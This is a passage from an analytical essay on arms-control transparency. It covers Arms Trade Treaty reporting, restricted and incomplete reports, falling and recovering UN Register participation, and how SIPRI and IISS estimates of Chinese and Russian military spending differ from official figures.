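The treaty's secretariat counts the reports. Nijs (2026) presented its latest figures to the members' annual conference on 27 August, in *Status of Reporting*. The ATT Monitor, a project of Control Arms, judges the content of the public reports. One of its researchers presented the results at an event two days earlier. The United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026) is an automatic transcript of that event.

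| What was counted | Result | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed for 2025 | 70 of 115 due (61%) | Nijs, August 2026 |
| Reports filed for 2024 | 78 of 113 due (69%) | Nijs, August 2026 |
| Restricted reports for 2025 | 30% of those filed | Nijs, August 2026 |
| Restricted reports for 2024 | 31% of those filed | Nijs, August 2026 |
| Reports for 2024 that declare exclusions | 15 of 50 public reports (30%) | Stohl and Bramlett, October 2025 |
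| "Meaningfully transparent" reports for 2024 | 26 of 113 due (23%) | ATT Monitor, August 2026 |
| Members that had never filed a report they owed | 23 of 113 (20%) | Stohl and Bramlett, October 2025 |

The 31 per cent also appears in the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026), which used figures from March. It is a share of the reports that governments filed, and is equivalent to about 21 per cent of all the members that owed one. The figure for exclusions covers only public reports, because outsiders can't see how many of the restricted ones also omit information.

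To count as meaningfully transparent, a report has to be public, separate the types of weapon, name the trading partners, distinguish authorised sales from actual deliveries, and give numbers or values. Restricted reports fail automatically, but roughly 53 of the reports for 2024 were public, so about half of those failed too, because they lacked detail. The share of reports that the Monitor counts as meaningfully transparent was almost half for 2015 and is now the lowest it has recorded. But more governments than the year before separated types of weapon and distinguished authorised from actual transfers, according to Control Arms' *Agenda Item 6* (2026), a statement to the conference.

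A report can still be informative when the government declares that it has left something out. The Monitor's researcher named the Netherlands and Poland among the most transparent governments, although both withheld information about Ukraine. Readers probably learn more from their reports than from Botswana's, which gave the source of every import as "various" states.

### Does permission bring in more governments?

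The usual argument for a clause like Article 13(3) is that it encourages governments to take part. If defence ministries had to reveal everything, some would refuse to report, and some governments would never have joined the treaty. An incomplete report is better than none, as UN experts argued about the Register in 2016.

At first sight the secretariat's figures count against this.

| Year covered | Filed, of those due | Share filed | Restricted share of those filed |
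|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 53 of 61 | 87% | 8% |
| 2018 | 72 of 92 | 78% | 22% |
| 2020 | 79 of 105 | 75% | 35% |
| 2022 | 80 of 110 | 73% | 33% |
| 2024 | 78 of 113 | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 70 of 115 | 61% | 30% |

Between 2015 and 2020, the restricted share more than quadrupled while the share of members filing fell by 12 percentage points, which is odd if secrecy encourages governments to file. But both figures fell after 2020, so the inverse correlation doesn't hold for the whole period.

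The membership also changed. Many of the countries that joined later had no established system for controlling arms exports and imports, so they had less information to draw on for their reports. According to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, 83 per cent of the 61 members that owed a report for 2015 had filed one for 2024 by March 2026, only slightly below the 87 per cent that filed for 2015. By the same calculation, only about half of the 52 members that joined later had filed. Most of the decline therefore comes from the newer members, and it would probably have happened even if nobody had restricted a report.

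Late filing exaggerates the recent part of the decline. The share for 2023 was 57 per cent at the time of the 2024 conference and has since risen to 72 per cent. The share for 2025, now 61 per cent, will probably rise too.

The most basic problem is that these figures can't be compared with a period when withholding wasn't allowed, because from the first year governments could exclude information and restrict reports. The figures also cover only countries that joined. If permission to withhold persuaded a secretive government to join and it then filed nothing, the clause would have added a member but lowered the treaty's reporting rate.

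Many governments that restrict their reports used to publish them, which the totals don't show. The number of reports rose by 25 between 2015 and 2024, and about 20 of the extra ones were restricted, as one would expect if secrecy brought in new participants. But Stohl and Bramlett found that, of the 22 governments that had filed restricted reports for 2024 by October 2025, ten had never filed any other kind, while eight had switched from public reporting. Permission to restrict reports may have persuaded the ten to take part, but it may simply have let the eight stop publishing theirs.

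Paraguay fits the defenders' account fairly well. It published its reports for several years up to 2019 and then stopped filing. It returned in 2025 with five years of reports, all restricted. But Paraguay has also told other members about its new digital records of arms transfers, so better records may explain its return. Botswana and Madagascar had filed only restricted reports until they published theirs for 2023. For them, restricted filing may have been a useful first step.

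Governments sometimes keep reports private for reasons other than secrecy. The Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) reports the results of a survey of governments that the center ran with SIPRI. Some cited security or sensitive information, some cited obligations under other agreements, and some had restricted their reports by mistake. Of the 42 Arms Trade Treaty members that had restricted a report at least once, 19 had also sent the UN Register a public report for the same year. They may have wanted to protect details that only the treaty report contained, such as data on small arms, but they can't have considered all the information secret.

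The war in Ukraine is a slightly better test of permission to exclude, because it suddenly gave many European governments something to hide. *Annual Reports 2023* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2024) shows that the share of public reports declaring exclusions rose from 27 per cent for 2021 to 39 per cent for 2022, while the share of members filing was 73 per cent for both years. Denmark, for instance, declared an exclusion for 2022 after seven years of open reporting, but it kept filing. Without permission to exclude, it might have filed anyway and revealed more. Still, governments sending weapons to a war are the most likely to stop reporting if they have to give every number, so the permission probably helped keep some of them filing.

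Permission to withhold information is unlikely to do much for the members that have never filed. There were 23 of these in October 2025, and 17 of them were among the world's least developed countries, small island states, or both. Delegates to the working group mentioned shortages of staff and weak institutions. A right to keep missile numbers secret does not help a ministry that has nobody to fill in the form. The Central African Republic and Togo did file their first reports in 2026.

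### Marked and silent omissions

If a government omits information without marking the omission, readers will believe that its figures are complete. Suppose it exports 100 missiles, 60 of them to a country at war, and reports only the other 40. Readers will take 40 as the total. If the government adds that it has withheld a delivery, they will know that 40 is a minimum.

Some marks of withheld information are much more useful than others. Belgium's note on its Sidewinders identifies the weapon and the recipient, so only the number is missing. Poland's note on donations identifies the recipient but not the weapons. A tick in the template's box applies to the whole report, so it could refer to a single price or to every missile sold that year. Sixteen governments declared exclusions for 2023, but Stohl and Bramlett found that only Belgium, Canada, Poland and Sweden explained what they had left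 out or why.

A box beside each line would be more informative, but it could also reveal what a government wants to hide. A government that is secretly arming a country can't put that country's name next to a blank. A single box for the whole report lets it admit that something is missing without showing where. Anyone drafting a secrecy clause for military AI chips would face the same choice. However, governments can tick a single box out of habit. All 16 had withheld information in at least one earlier report, so readers learned little from another tick.

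Silent omissions are hard to prove. Slovenia ticked "no" for 2023 and listed no exports to Ukraine, but SIPRI estimates that it may have delivered 20 armoured vehicles there that year. Stohl and Bramlett warn that SIPRI and governments may define a transfer differently, so this may not be an omission. An import report from Ukraine could settle the question, but Ukraine has not joined the treaty and doesn't have to file one. Exports often lack a matching import report. The ATT Monitor counted about 500,000 exported major weapons in the public reports for 2024 but only 30,000 imported ones, mainly because many of the largest importers are not members.

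It is easier to notice when a country leaves a whole section out of its report than when it leaves out a single line. The United Kingdom reported no arms imports for 2015 to 2021, although the Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, ranked it among the ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s. Anyone who knew that would have realised the reports were incomplete.

The choice of form can also hide the fact that a government withheld information. A member that sends the treaty secretariat its Register return is using a form with no box for withheld information. Canada and the Netherlands have added notes to theirs to show what was missing, but without a note, readers can't tell whether a return is complete. Treaty reports can also be passed on to the Register, and according to Nijs, 41 of the 70 governments that reported for 2025 allowed this. An omission that a government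 marked in its treaty report could therefore appear in the Register unmarked.

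## Who reports, who does not, and who uses the returns

Most governments do not send the Register a return. In 2025 it received 75 returns from the UN's 193 members. Reporting has partly recovered since 2021 but is still below its level in the early 2000s.

The table lists returns by the year in which governments filed them. They normally cover the year before.

| Filed in | UN Register | UN spending report | OSCE exchanges (57 members) |
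|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2000s | Over 110 a year | 81 at its peak, for 2001 | – |
| 2021 | 41 | Between 30 and 46 | – |
| 2022 | 56 or 57 | Between 30 and 46 | 40 on arms trade |
| 2023 | 70, 74 or 75 | 62, 63 or 64 | 51 on military units, 36 on arms trade |
| 2024 | 65 or 69 | 57 | – |
| 2025 | 75 | – | – |
| 2026 | About 72 by late August | – | – |

The OSCE figures and the lowest figures for 2023 come from Wezeman and Wezeman, who also found that around three-fifths of all states took part in none of these exchanges that year.

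### Why the counts differ

Some cells contain several numbers because no single list of returns is complete. The UN Secretary-General publishes the Register returns that arrive on time, and UNODA keeps an online database. Wezeman and Wezeman found gaps in both, so they combined the two, asked UNODA about the remaining gaps, and counted whatever was public on 31 December. Their total therefore omits any return that arrived in January, which other counts can include.

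Other differences look like slips. In its yearbook for 2024, UNODA reports 65 returns to the Register in the introduction and 69 in the section on the Register. The second figure is probably right, because the regional numbers in that section add up to 69. By the same check, 75 is more likely to be right than 74 for 2023, and 64 more likely than 63 for that year's spending reports. These small discrepancies can distort a comparison between years. Participation appears to fall by ten if 75 is used for 2023 and 65 for 2024, but hardly changes if the figures used are 70 and 69.

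The 2026 figure is the least certain. In August the Arms Trade Treaty secretariat listed "68 + 4" Register reports covering 2025, apparently meaning 68 in the database plus 4 that UNODA had posted only on its website. By the same method it counted 76 for the previous year, close to UNODA's 75, so this reading is probably correct. Late returns may still raise the total, but the recovery seems to have levelled off at a little over a third of the UN's members.

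### The main absentees

Most large arms exporters report to the Register. Wezeman and Wezeman found that only Russia, among the ten largest in 2018–22, filed nothing for 2022. It had missed only one earlier year, 2011. Importers have a worse record. Saudi Arabia has never filed, Egypt has filed once (for 1992), and Qatar three times. Pakistan filed 22 times but stopped after its return for 2015.

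The absentees matter more than their number suggests. According to figures from SIPRI (2026), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Pakistan were three of the world's five largest arms importers in 2021–25 and together took 17.4 per cent of all imports. Exporters' returns can fill part of the gap, but the US return for 2022 omitted at least 12 combat aircraft delivered to Qatar, and Qatar filed no return that could have revealed the omission.

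Four of the five biggest military spenders in 2022 filed nothing for that year in the spending report. The United States last filed a return for 2015, Russia for 2020 and China for 2021. Saudi Arabia has never filed one.

Governments that do not report rarely explain why, and not having to explain is one advantage of a voluntary system for them. Egypt is an exception, since it has argued openly that the Register should include weapons of mass destruction. Russia's complaint about reciprocity in the OSCE does not easily apply to the Register, because most of Russia's Western opponents publish their Register returns.

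A country can keep reporting while its returns become less informative. SIPRI estimates that China's arms imports fell by 72 per cent between 2016–20 and 2021–25 as domestic production replaced them. An honest Chinese return on imports therefore reveals much less about China's new weapons than it did a few years ago.

### Why participation fell

Staff shortages explain some late or missing returns, such as the American one due in 2022, which arrived a year late. Smaller ministries have fewer staff to spare. SIPRI's *Transparency in Armaments in South East Asia* (2024) identifies practical obstacles that include staff turnover and the short time between the UN's request and the deadline. In 2026 UNODA sent its request in February for returns due on 31 May. An official who takes over the job in April and has to collect figures from the army, navy, air force and customs service could easily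 miss that deadline.

But a shortage of staff is a poor explanation for long gaps in reporting. The United States publishes its military budget in great detail, yet by the end of 2023 it had failed to send the UN a spending return for seven years in a row. Someone could have copied the total onto the single-figure form in a few minutes, so probably nobody in Washington thought it worth doing.

UN experts recommended the single-figure form in 2017 to make reporting easier, but only four governments used it in 2024, according to UNODA. That year 26 used the simplified form, 23 used the full standardized one, and another four filed nil reports. If paperwork were the main obstacle, many governments should have switched to the single-figure form or started reporting with it. An easier form apparently does little when a government has no interest in reporting or its ministries can't agree on who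 should do it.

The evidence for reporting fatigue is better in Europe. The OSCE asks its members for data on their arms trade in the same categories and format as the Register, so a government can send the same return to both. Yet for 2022, seven OSCE members reported only to the Register and three only to the OSCE. All ten had collected the figures, and secrecy can't explain why they sent them to only one organisation, because both put the returns online.

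Fatigue may also explain why so many nil returns disappeared. In 2007 just over half of the Register's 113 returns were nil, so about 55 had something to declare. In 2024 eight of 69 were nil, so 61 had something to declare. On these figures, the loss of nil returns accounts for the whole decline between the two years. The comparison is rough because some of the 61 may have covered only small arms; 35 listed exports of major weapons and 32 listed imports of them. A government that neither buys nor sells tanks gains little from confirming this every year, and an official could easily let the report lapse. The UN now accepts a "rolling" nil return, presumably so that such governments can file once for several years.

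If this is right, the fall from over 110 returns did less damage than it seems to have done. The totals count every return equally, but neighbouring states lose almost nothing when a small island with no army stops filing nil reports, and a good deal more when a country like Pakistan stops reporting.

Regional politics explains a different group of absences. For 2022, the Register received 37 returns from Europe but only two from the Middle East, although the region's governments buy huge quantities of weapons and can afford the staff to prepare returns. Egypt's objection about weapons of mass destruction is probably part of the reason. It can't be the only one, because Saudi Arabia has also stayed out of the spending report, where the lack of a nuclear weapons category matters much less. Governments that see their neighbours as enemies may simply prefer not to reveal what they have.

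In 2024 eight African governments reported to the Register and none submitted the spending report, even though a UN fund had paid for work to promote it in West Africa. Lack of staff is a plausible cause of the low reporting, and the Register's focus on heavy weapons probably contributes.

SIPRI also finds that states are generally becoming less willing to accept transparency measures that they think could help their adversaries. This fits Russia's behaviour in the OSCE since 2022, and perhaps the decline in reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty, but it fits the UN Register poorly because the number of returns rose in the same period.

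### Why it partly recovered

UNODA gives part of the credit to the reuse of Arms Trade Treaty reports as Register returns. The Arms Trade Treaty secretariat's figures begin with reports for 2021:

| Year covered | Treaty reports passed to the UN | Share of treaty reports filed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 39% |
| 2022 | 35 | 44% |
| 2023 | 41 | 51% |
| 2024 | 41 | 53% |
| 2025 | 41 | 59% |

The timing fits, since governments filed their reports for 2021 in 2022, when the Register began to recover. But the Register gained only about 15 returns that year, so probably at least half of the 31 governments would have reported to it anyway. The next year, shared reports rose by four and Register returns by about 14. Wezeman and Wezeman attribute most of that rise in returns to ten more states in the Americas.

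The spending report also recovered, from at most 46 returns in each of the previous five years to 62 in 2023. No treaty supplies it with returns, so something other than treaty sharing must have helped. Wezeman and Wezeman point to a special effort by UNODA to encourage reporting to both instruments, and to what seemed to be a growing awareness that transparency matters.

Encouraging governments to report may not raise participation for long. In April 2024 UNODA and SIPRI ran online training on the spending report for more than 60 government representatives, but the number of reports fell from 64 to 57 that year. The Register's workshops in May drew more than 50 representatives, but the number of reports to it fell from 75 to 69 before returning to 75 in 2025. The training may have prevented a steeper fall, or taken a year to help. With numbers this small, a few staff changes could produce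 the same pattern.

Sharing makes the Register less dependent on anyone remembering to file, but it can't bring in Russia, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt or Pakistan, which have not joined the treaty. Treaty reports also cover only trade, so a government that reports this way adds nothing about its holdings. Of the 69 returns in 2024, 15 gave holdings and five gave purchases from national production, both slightly more than the year before. Even after the recovery, fewer than one in twelve UN members reports its weapons holdings through the Register.

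### Who reads the returns

Governments report in order to influence what other governments think. According to UNODA, the data can encourage restraint, give early warning and supplement the work of research institutes.

Researchers' use of the returns is easy to document. They regularly compare returns with one another and with other records, which is how they found Turkmenistan's strange list of exports and Italy's 918 undelivered vehicles. It is much harder to find cases in which a government questioned another about its return, or changed its mind about a neighbour because of one. Neither UNODA's yearbook account of the Register nor the survey by Wezeman and Wezeman gives an example.

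This is weak evidence that it never happens. If an Asian defence ministry noticed an odd number in a neighbour's return, it would probably raise the matter in private, and neither side would have much reason to publicise it. An intelligence analyst who lowered an estimate after reading a return would not announce it either. But the Register makes such conversations less likely, because it has no procedure for them. Members of the Global Exchange can raise doubts at a yearly meeting. A government with a question about a Register return has to start the conversation itself, and the other government has no duty to answer.

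The best-documented case of one government questioning another is Ukraine's use of the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its troop movements. But Ukraine was responding to troops it already knew about, not to a figure in Russia's annual data.

Many returns also contain little that a foreign ministry could not find elsewhere. A SIPRI guide explains how officials can prepare a UN spending return from their country's public budget. A foreign analyst can often get the same information, in more detail and several months earlier, by reading that budget. The return is more useful where budgets are secret or hard to compare, but governments with such budgets are probably less likely to file.

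Governments have made more visible use of the Register's categories than of its numbers. They have borrowed the categories for other agreements and for arms embargoes. An agreed definition of combat aircraft, for example, has been useful even to people who may never have looked up how many a country has.

### What the UN has asked its experts to find out

Participation in the Register and use of its returns probably affect each other. If the most worrying countries don't report, other governments have less reason to read the returns, and if nobody reads them, officials have less reason to prepare them. A Register with a wider scope might interest more governments, but it would also give them more to fill in.

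In 2022 the General Assembly asked a group of experts to explore how the three are related, according to UNODA. The group had 19 members and an Argentine chair, Jimena Schiaffino. It met for three separate weeks between December 2024 and May 2025, and its report is UN document A/80/121. The group evidently did not settle the question, because the General Assembly asked the next group to study it again in resolution 80/28.

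Of the 69 returns for 2024, 56 included data on small arms, far more than listed exports or imports of any major weapon. Supporters of a wider Register can fairly argue that most governments have something to report on small arms, although including them has not brought back the governments that stopped reporting.

Participation is also highest among the governments that need the returns least. In 2024 Eastern Europe and the UN's group of Western European and other states supplied 41 of the 69 returns, and most of these countries already exchange far more detailed data through the OSCE or as NATO allies. The Middle East has one of the worst reporting records even though governments there fear their neighbours' weapons, which suggests that such fear is not what makes governments report.

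Resolution 80/28 makes one change that supporters of reporting on holdings had wanted for decades. As quoted by UNODA, the General Assembly now "calls upon" governments to supply data on holdings and national production, wording it previously used only for trade. The Assembly still limits the request to states "in a position to do so" and describes the information as voluntary, but it also refers them to standardized forms. This is close to the compromise that Japan proposed in 1997 and opponents of expansion refused.

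## Official figures compared with independent estimates

Saudi Arabia has never sent the UN a report on its military spending, but SIPRI (2026) estimates that it spent $83.2 billion in 2025, the eighth highest total in the world. Such published estimates provide information about states that don't report and a check on those that do. SIPRI covers military spending and the arms trade. The other leading source, the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) in London, has published The Military Balance, a survey of the world's armed forces, since 1959.

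### How the estimators work

SIPRI's *Sources and methods* ranks official documents and governments' answers to questionnaires from SIPRI, the UN and the OSCE first, followed by international statistics that quote official figures, then specialist journals and newspapers. SIPRI assumes that a government's figures are accurate unless it finds convincing evidence against them. It makes its own estimate mainly when the official figure covers less than SIPRI's definition of military spending. That definition includes pay, pensions, running costs, weapons, research, bases, military aid to other countries, and paramilitary forces equipped to fight, but excludes veterans' benefits and civil defence.

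SIPRI puts brackets around estimated figures in its published tables but doesn't give a range. Saudi Arabia's $83.2 billion is in brackets, so readers can tell that the figure is uncertain, but not whether it could be wrong by $2 billion or $20 billion. If a government publishes nothing, SIPRI leaves the entry blank.

SIPRI tracks the arms trade by using open sources, including governments' own reports, to record deliveries of major weapons. It gives each type of weapon a fixed value based on production cost rather than the price paid, so ten fighters given to an ally count the same as ten sold at full price.

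IISS counts weapons as well as military spending. *The Military Balance 2024* covers more than 170 countries and lists equipment by model, which few governments do in their returns to the Register. IISS asks every government for help, receives it from many, and estimates some of the missing figures. It explained in the 2006 edition that most changes to entries reflect real changes in a country's forces, but that some result from reassessing earlier evidence.

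SIPRI and IISS estimates can differ widely. SIPRI puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, while the IISS figure, given in McGerty and Dewey's *Global defence spending continues to grow amid geopolitical uncertainty* (2026), is $2,630 billion. The $257 billion difference is larger than China's official defence budget.

### China's budget

China announced a defence budget of 1.784665 trillion yuan for 2025. Xinhua's *China to increase defense budget by 7.2 percent in 2025* (2025) converted this to about $249 billion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, converts the same budget to $246.5 billion in *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* That paper also collects several of the estimates below.

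| Source | Year | Billion dollars | Compared with that year's official budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 2025 | 246.5 | – |
| SIPRI | 2025 | 336 | 36% higher |
| IISS | 2025 | 341 | 38% higher |
| US Defense Department's range, applied to the 2025 budget | 2025 | 325–402 | 32–63% higher |
| Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham | 2024 | 471 | About twice as high |
| US Senator Dan Sullivan | 2023 | About 700 | About three times as high |

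Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham make the most useful attempt to explain the gap in *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (2024). They added the main items that China's budget leaves out, then adjusted the result for lower Chinese prices. Their figures for 2024, in billions of dollars, exclude nuclear weapons, space and intelligence.

| Item | At the market exchange rate | Adjusted for prices | Basis |
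|---|---|---|---|
| Official budget | 232.0 | 321.0 | Published |
| People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force | 25.5 | 30.9 | Mostly published |
| Pensions and support for families | 37.1 | 79.2 | Partly published |
| Additional research and development | 34.8 | 34.8 | Estimated |
| Coast guard | 2.7 | 3.2 | Estimated |
| Military construction | 0.7 | 2.2 | Published |
| Total | 333 | 471 | |

The omitted items account for $101 billion of the gap and the price adjustment for another $138 billion. Other countries also omit items. The United States, for example, pays for its coast guard and veterans' care from other budgets, and when Fravel and colleagues added similar items to the American total, it rose to between $1,229 billion and $1,319 billion. China's defence budget also covers some things that most countries' don't, such as disaster relief and offices for retired senior officers.

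Guesswork mainly affects the items omitted from the official figures. Research and the coast guard, which the three authors had to estimate, make up 37 per cent of the $101 billion. If all the spending on pensions and families were also estimated, the estimated share would be 74 per cent.

SIPRI's estimate of military research spending depends heavily on one assumption. SIPRI takes the central government's science budget, subtracts the share that goes to civilian agencies with published accounts, and assumes that 90 per cent of the remainder is military. If the share were 60 per cent, the estimate would be a third lower. SIPRI describes estimates of such spending as "educated guesswork". China's UN return for 2020 lists research under equipment, inside the official budget, so that budget may already include some of the research spending that independent estimators add to it.

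The estimates could also be too low. *Military Expenditure* (IISS, 2022) discusses several possible omissions. Chinese arms companies raise money on financial markets and from state-backed investment funds. By one calculation, they raised the equivalent of 27 per cent of the official defence budget between 2013 and 2020, but nobody knows how much of it paid for military work. Other researchers compared the arms companies' revenue with the government's estimated spending on weapons and found an unexplained gap of $26–32 billion a year, even after allowing for exports.

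### Converting yuan into dollars

The price adjustment uses purchasing power parity, an exchange rate based on what money buys in each country. A Chinese sergeant earns about 7,300 yuan a month, or $1,014 at the market rate, while an American sergeant with similar experience earns about $2,730. At these wages, 2.7 yuan buy as much of a sergeant's time as one dollar. The rate depends heavily on what the money is spent on, as these conversions of the same 100 billion yuan show.

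| Yuan per dollar | Basis of the rate | 100 billion yuan becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 9.3 | Machinery and equipment, 2017 | $10.8 billion |
| 6.8 | Market exchange rate, 2017 | $14.7 billion |
| 4.2 | Prices across the whole economy, 2017 | $23.8 billion |
| 2.7 | Pay of sergeants, 2024 | $37.0 billion |
| 1.2 | The economist Peter Robertson's estimate for military labour | $83.3 billion |

Machinery costs more in China than the market exchange rate suggests, partly because many advanced components are imported. Fravel and colleagues therefore used separate rates for personnel, operations and equipment. They criticise the highest estimates for applying the economy-wide rate to fighters and submarines, and for adding items only to China's total. For example, a 2020 study by Frederico Bartels of the Heritage Foundation subtracted research spending from the American budget but left it in the Chinese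 total. Counting the same items for both countries, Fravel and colleagues put China's spending at 36 to 38 per cent of America's.

Robertson has the stronger argument on soldiers' pay. In 2019 China spent an estimated $71 billion on 2 million military personnel, or about $35,500 each, and the United States spent $157 billion on 1.4 million, or about $112,000 each. Robertson argues that most of the difference comes from wages in the wider economy, not from the quality of the soldiers. Fravel and colleagues reply that American troops have better training and more experience. That may be true, but a budget comparison is supposed to measure the resources that go into an army, not how well it would fight. Fravel and colleagues' use of actual military pay still seems better than Robertson's figure of 1.2, which comes from indirect measures of wages and skills.

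They also point out that China has fewer modern fighters, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than they would expect from a country spending $700 billion a year. This comparison is useful because people can count ships without seeing a budget. However, the United States has outspent China for decades and still has much of what it bought, so China could have fewer ships and aircraft even if the two countries now spent the same.

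The $700 billion figure is probably far too high, but differences in purchasing power are large enough that the official $246.5 billion is also a poor guide to what China can buy. Few critics of that figure dispute the arithmetic. In *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, Beaver (2024) recommends that the US government train new economists to estimate Chinese military spending, as it did to study Soviet spending.

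### Russia's wartime budget

Russia's official defence budget for 2025 was 13.5 trillion roubles ($161.2 billion). McGerty and Dewey estimate 15.6 trillion ($186.2 billion) under NATO's broader definition, 16 per cent more. SIPRI's figure is $190 billion, and in an earlier study of the budget it estimated planned spending at 15.5 trillion roubles, so the independent estimates are unusually close.

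Although the figures for the total agree, outsiders can see little of how the money is spent. SIPRI reports that the secret part of Russia's National Defence budget rose from about 73 per cent in 2024 to 79 per cent in 2025. Russia also added a new heading, "Classified social policy", which suggests that some of the war's social costs have moved into the secret part. McGerty and Dewey think even the broader total is too low, because regional governments and civilian ministries pay for some of the war.

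Adjusting for prices also changes how military budgets compare. According to the 2022 IISS paper, Russia's military budget was around 11 times Ukraine's at market exchange rates but only six or seven times as large when adjusted for military prices, because Ukrainian wages were so low.

The institutes agree less about growth. SIPRI found that Russia's spending rose by 5.9 per cent in real terms in 2025, while IISS found a rise of 3 per cent. This gap is a problem because SIPRI recommends its figures mainly for following one country over time. The difference is even larger for Ukraine, where SIPRI estimates spending of $84.1 billion and IISS gives a defence budget of $44.4 billion. These two figures probably measure different things, since a country at war can spend far more than its original budget.

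### Seventeen missing aircraft

Comparing the number of aircraft delivered avoids the problem of prices. The US return to the Register for 2022 listed 44 combat aircraft but left out at least 17 that Wezeman and Wezeman found in SIPRI's arms trade records. Those aircraft may be missing for different reasons.

The aircraft for India was probably a P-8, a converted airliner that hunts submarines, and the four for South Korea may have been P-8s too. The P-8 carries torpedoes and missiles, so SIPRI can reasonably count it as a combat aircraft, but an American official might have considered it a patrol aircraft and left it out.

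This explanation doesn't work for the 12 that went to Qatar, which was receiving F-15s at the time, because a fighter fits any definition of combat aircraft. The official may have used a different delivery date, since a buyer can take ownership of an aircraft in the United States and train pilots there before flying it home. Or someone may have left out a line. The US return for 2020 omitted about 50 F-35s, which suggests a recurring problem in how officials compile the return.

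### Declared weapons and IISS counts

IISS and Register figures for the same army can also differ without any misreporting, because the two use different counting rules. Borland, the invented country with an ageing army, declares its holdings to the Register. The table shows how IISS would count some of the same weapons, assuming that Borland's old tanks weigh 36 tonnes and have 100 mm guns.

| What Borland has | Its declaration | IISS's main total |
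|---|---|---|
| 300 tanks, half of them in storage | 300 battle tanks | 150 main battle tanks |
| 6 launchers and 600 rockets | 606 missiles and launchers | 6 launchers |
| 100 armed training aircraft | 100 combat aircraft | 100 combat-capable aircraft |

Borland's tank total is higher than the IISS figure because Borland counted everything it owns, while IISS leaves stored equipment out of its main totals. A reader who compared only the two totals might wrongly accuse Borland of doubling the size of its army. The missile totals differ because IISS counts launchers, not missiles. If Borland's tanks weighed 30 tonnes, they would still be battle tanks under the Register's rules, but IISS would classify them as light tanks and list no main battle tanks for Borland.

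Whether a count includes stored equipment matters in a long war. By early 2024, according to IISS, Russia had lost more than 2,900 main battle tanks in Ukraine, about as many as it had in active service when it invaded. It kept fighting partly by taking thousands of older tanks out of storage, at times perhaps 90 a month. Anyone who had looked only at the active total would have expected Russia to run out of tanks. A declaration that listed active and stored tanks separately would avoid this mistake.

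### Working out why two figures differ

The cases above suggest different tests for different causes.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different definition | The gap closes when both sides count the same items | Borland's tanks; much of the gap for China |
| Clerical error | The missing items are public elsewhere, or the error makes the government look worse | Italy's 918 undelivered vehicles; probably the fighters for Qatar |
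| Estimator's error | The estimate changes a lot when the forces or budget have not | Possibly the US Defense Department's early estimates for China |
| False statement | The gap remains after both sides use the same definition and dates, and the government had something to hide | None proved in the China, Russia or US comparisons |

In 2002 the Defense Department said China might be spending four times its official budget or more. By 2025 its upper estimate was only 63 per cent above the budget. The gap may have narrowed partly because China has moved some items into the official budget. From 2020, for example, SIPRI no longer added arms imports separately. But the early estimate may also have been much too high, and outsiders have no audited figure to test it against.

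Governments can also use a definition to mislead. For years the Soviet Union published a defence budget of around 20 billion roubles. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev announced a figure of 77.3 billion. Soviet officials had by then explained that the old figure left out the cost of buying and developing weapons, so it was arguably accurate for what it covered. But the government had long presented it as the defence budget without explaining this, which misled foreign readers much as a false figure would have.

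### When the estimators rely on the same sources

When SIPRI, IISS and a government give similar figures, the agreement is often closer to one piece of evidence than three, because both institutes use official budgets, including figures that governments report to the UN and the OSCE. If a government publishes a false but plausible budget, SIPRI will normally repeat it until someone finds good evidence against it.

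The institutes also share methods. Both base their estimates for China on methods that grew out of research by the political scientist Shaoguang Wang in the 1990s. After each revised its method in 2020 and 2021, the average gap between their estimates fell from $20 billion to $7 billion. Both may have become more accurate, or they may only be making more similar assumptions. SIPRI also uses IISS data to estimate growth in China's coast guard spending. The number of ships listed in the IISS's The Military Balance rose by an average of 16 per cent a year between 2015 and 2019, and SIPRI assumes that spending rose at a similar rate.

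Governments use these estimates in turn. The British Ministry of Defence uses data from NATO, SIPRI and IISS for its own comparisons, according to its *Background quality report* on international defence statistics. An official figure can therefore pass from one government to SIPRI, and then to another government, without anyone having checked it.

For this reason, readers can often learn more from a disagreement with an official figure than from a match. SIPRI could have copied the 44 aircraft from the American return, but it must have found the other 17 in another source. Independent evidence is also easier to find for weapons than for spending, because a satellite can photograph a new destroyer but not how much a government spent on it.

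### What a declaration adds

A UN return adds little to a detailed public budget like that of the United States. China's returns are more useful because they divide its budget into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Its official announcement gives only a total, and its occasional defence white papers don't cover every year. According to CSIS, the UN now has such figures from China for eight years. Equipment's share rose from 37.2 per cent in 2020 to 42.4 per cent in 2024, a shift that outsiders would struggle to estimate.

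This breakdown also affects purchasing-power estimates. If China moved 100 billion yuan from pay to equipment, the total in yuan would stay the same, but at the rates in the table above, the value of that 100 billion would fall from $37.0 billion to $10.8 billion. Fravel and colleagues needed a breakdown of this kind to apply their separate rates. So even analysts who distrust China's total depend partly on China's own breakdown of it, which they have no good way to check.

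A declaration would add the most information where no estimate exists. SIPRI has had no usable spending data from the United Arab Emirates since 2014, from Uzbekistan since 2003 or from Turkmenistan since 1999, and it leaves all three out of its world total. If the Emirates sent the UN a figure, it would end a gap of more than ten years. Researchers could reject the figure if it was absurdly low compared with the country's known arms imports. But if the government reported $20 billion and really spent $28 billion, researchers would probably have no way to tell.

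## When an unverified declaration is believable

If a government can understate its military spending by $8 billion without anyone noticing, other governments need some other reason to believe its figure. Since the 1970s, economists and political scientists have found several conditions under which an unchecked statement still deserves belief, but a return to the UN Register meets few of them.

### Two governments that file the same return

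Suppose a government declares 300 tanks. Before reading the declaration, its neighbour saw a 60 per cent chance that the government was restrained and had 300 tanks, and a 40 per cent chance that it was arming and had 500. The government would want to appear restrained in either case, whether to keep the neighbour from buying weapons out of fear or to keep it from buying them in time to respond to a real build-up. It would therefore declare 300 tanks either way, so the neighbour should still put the chance of restraint at 60 per cent.

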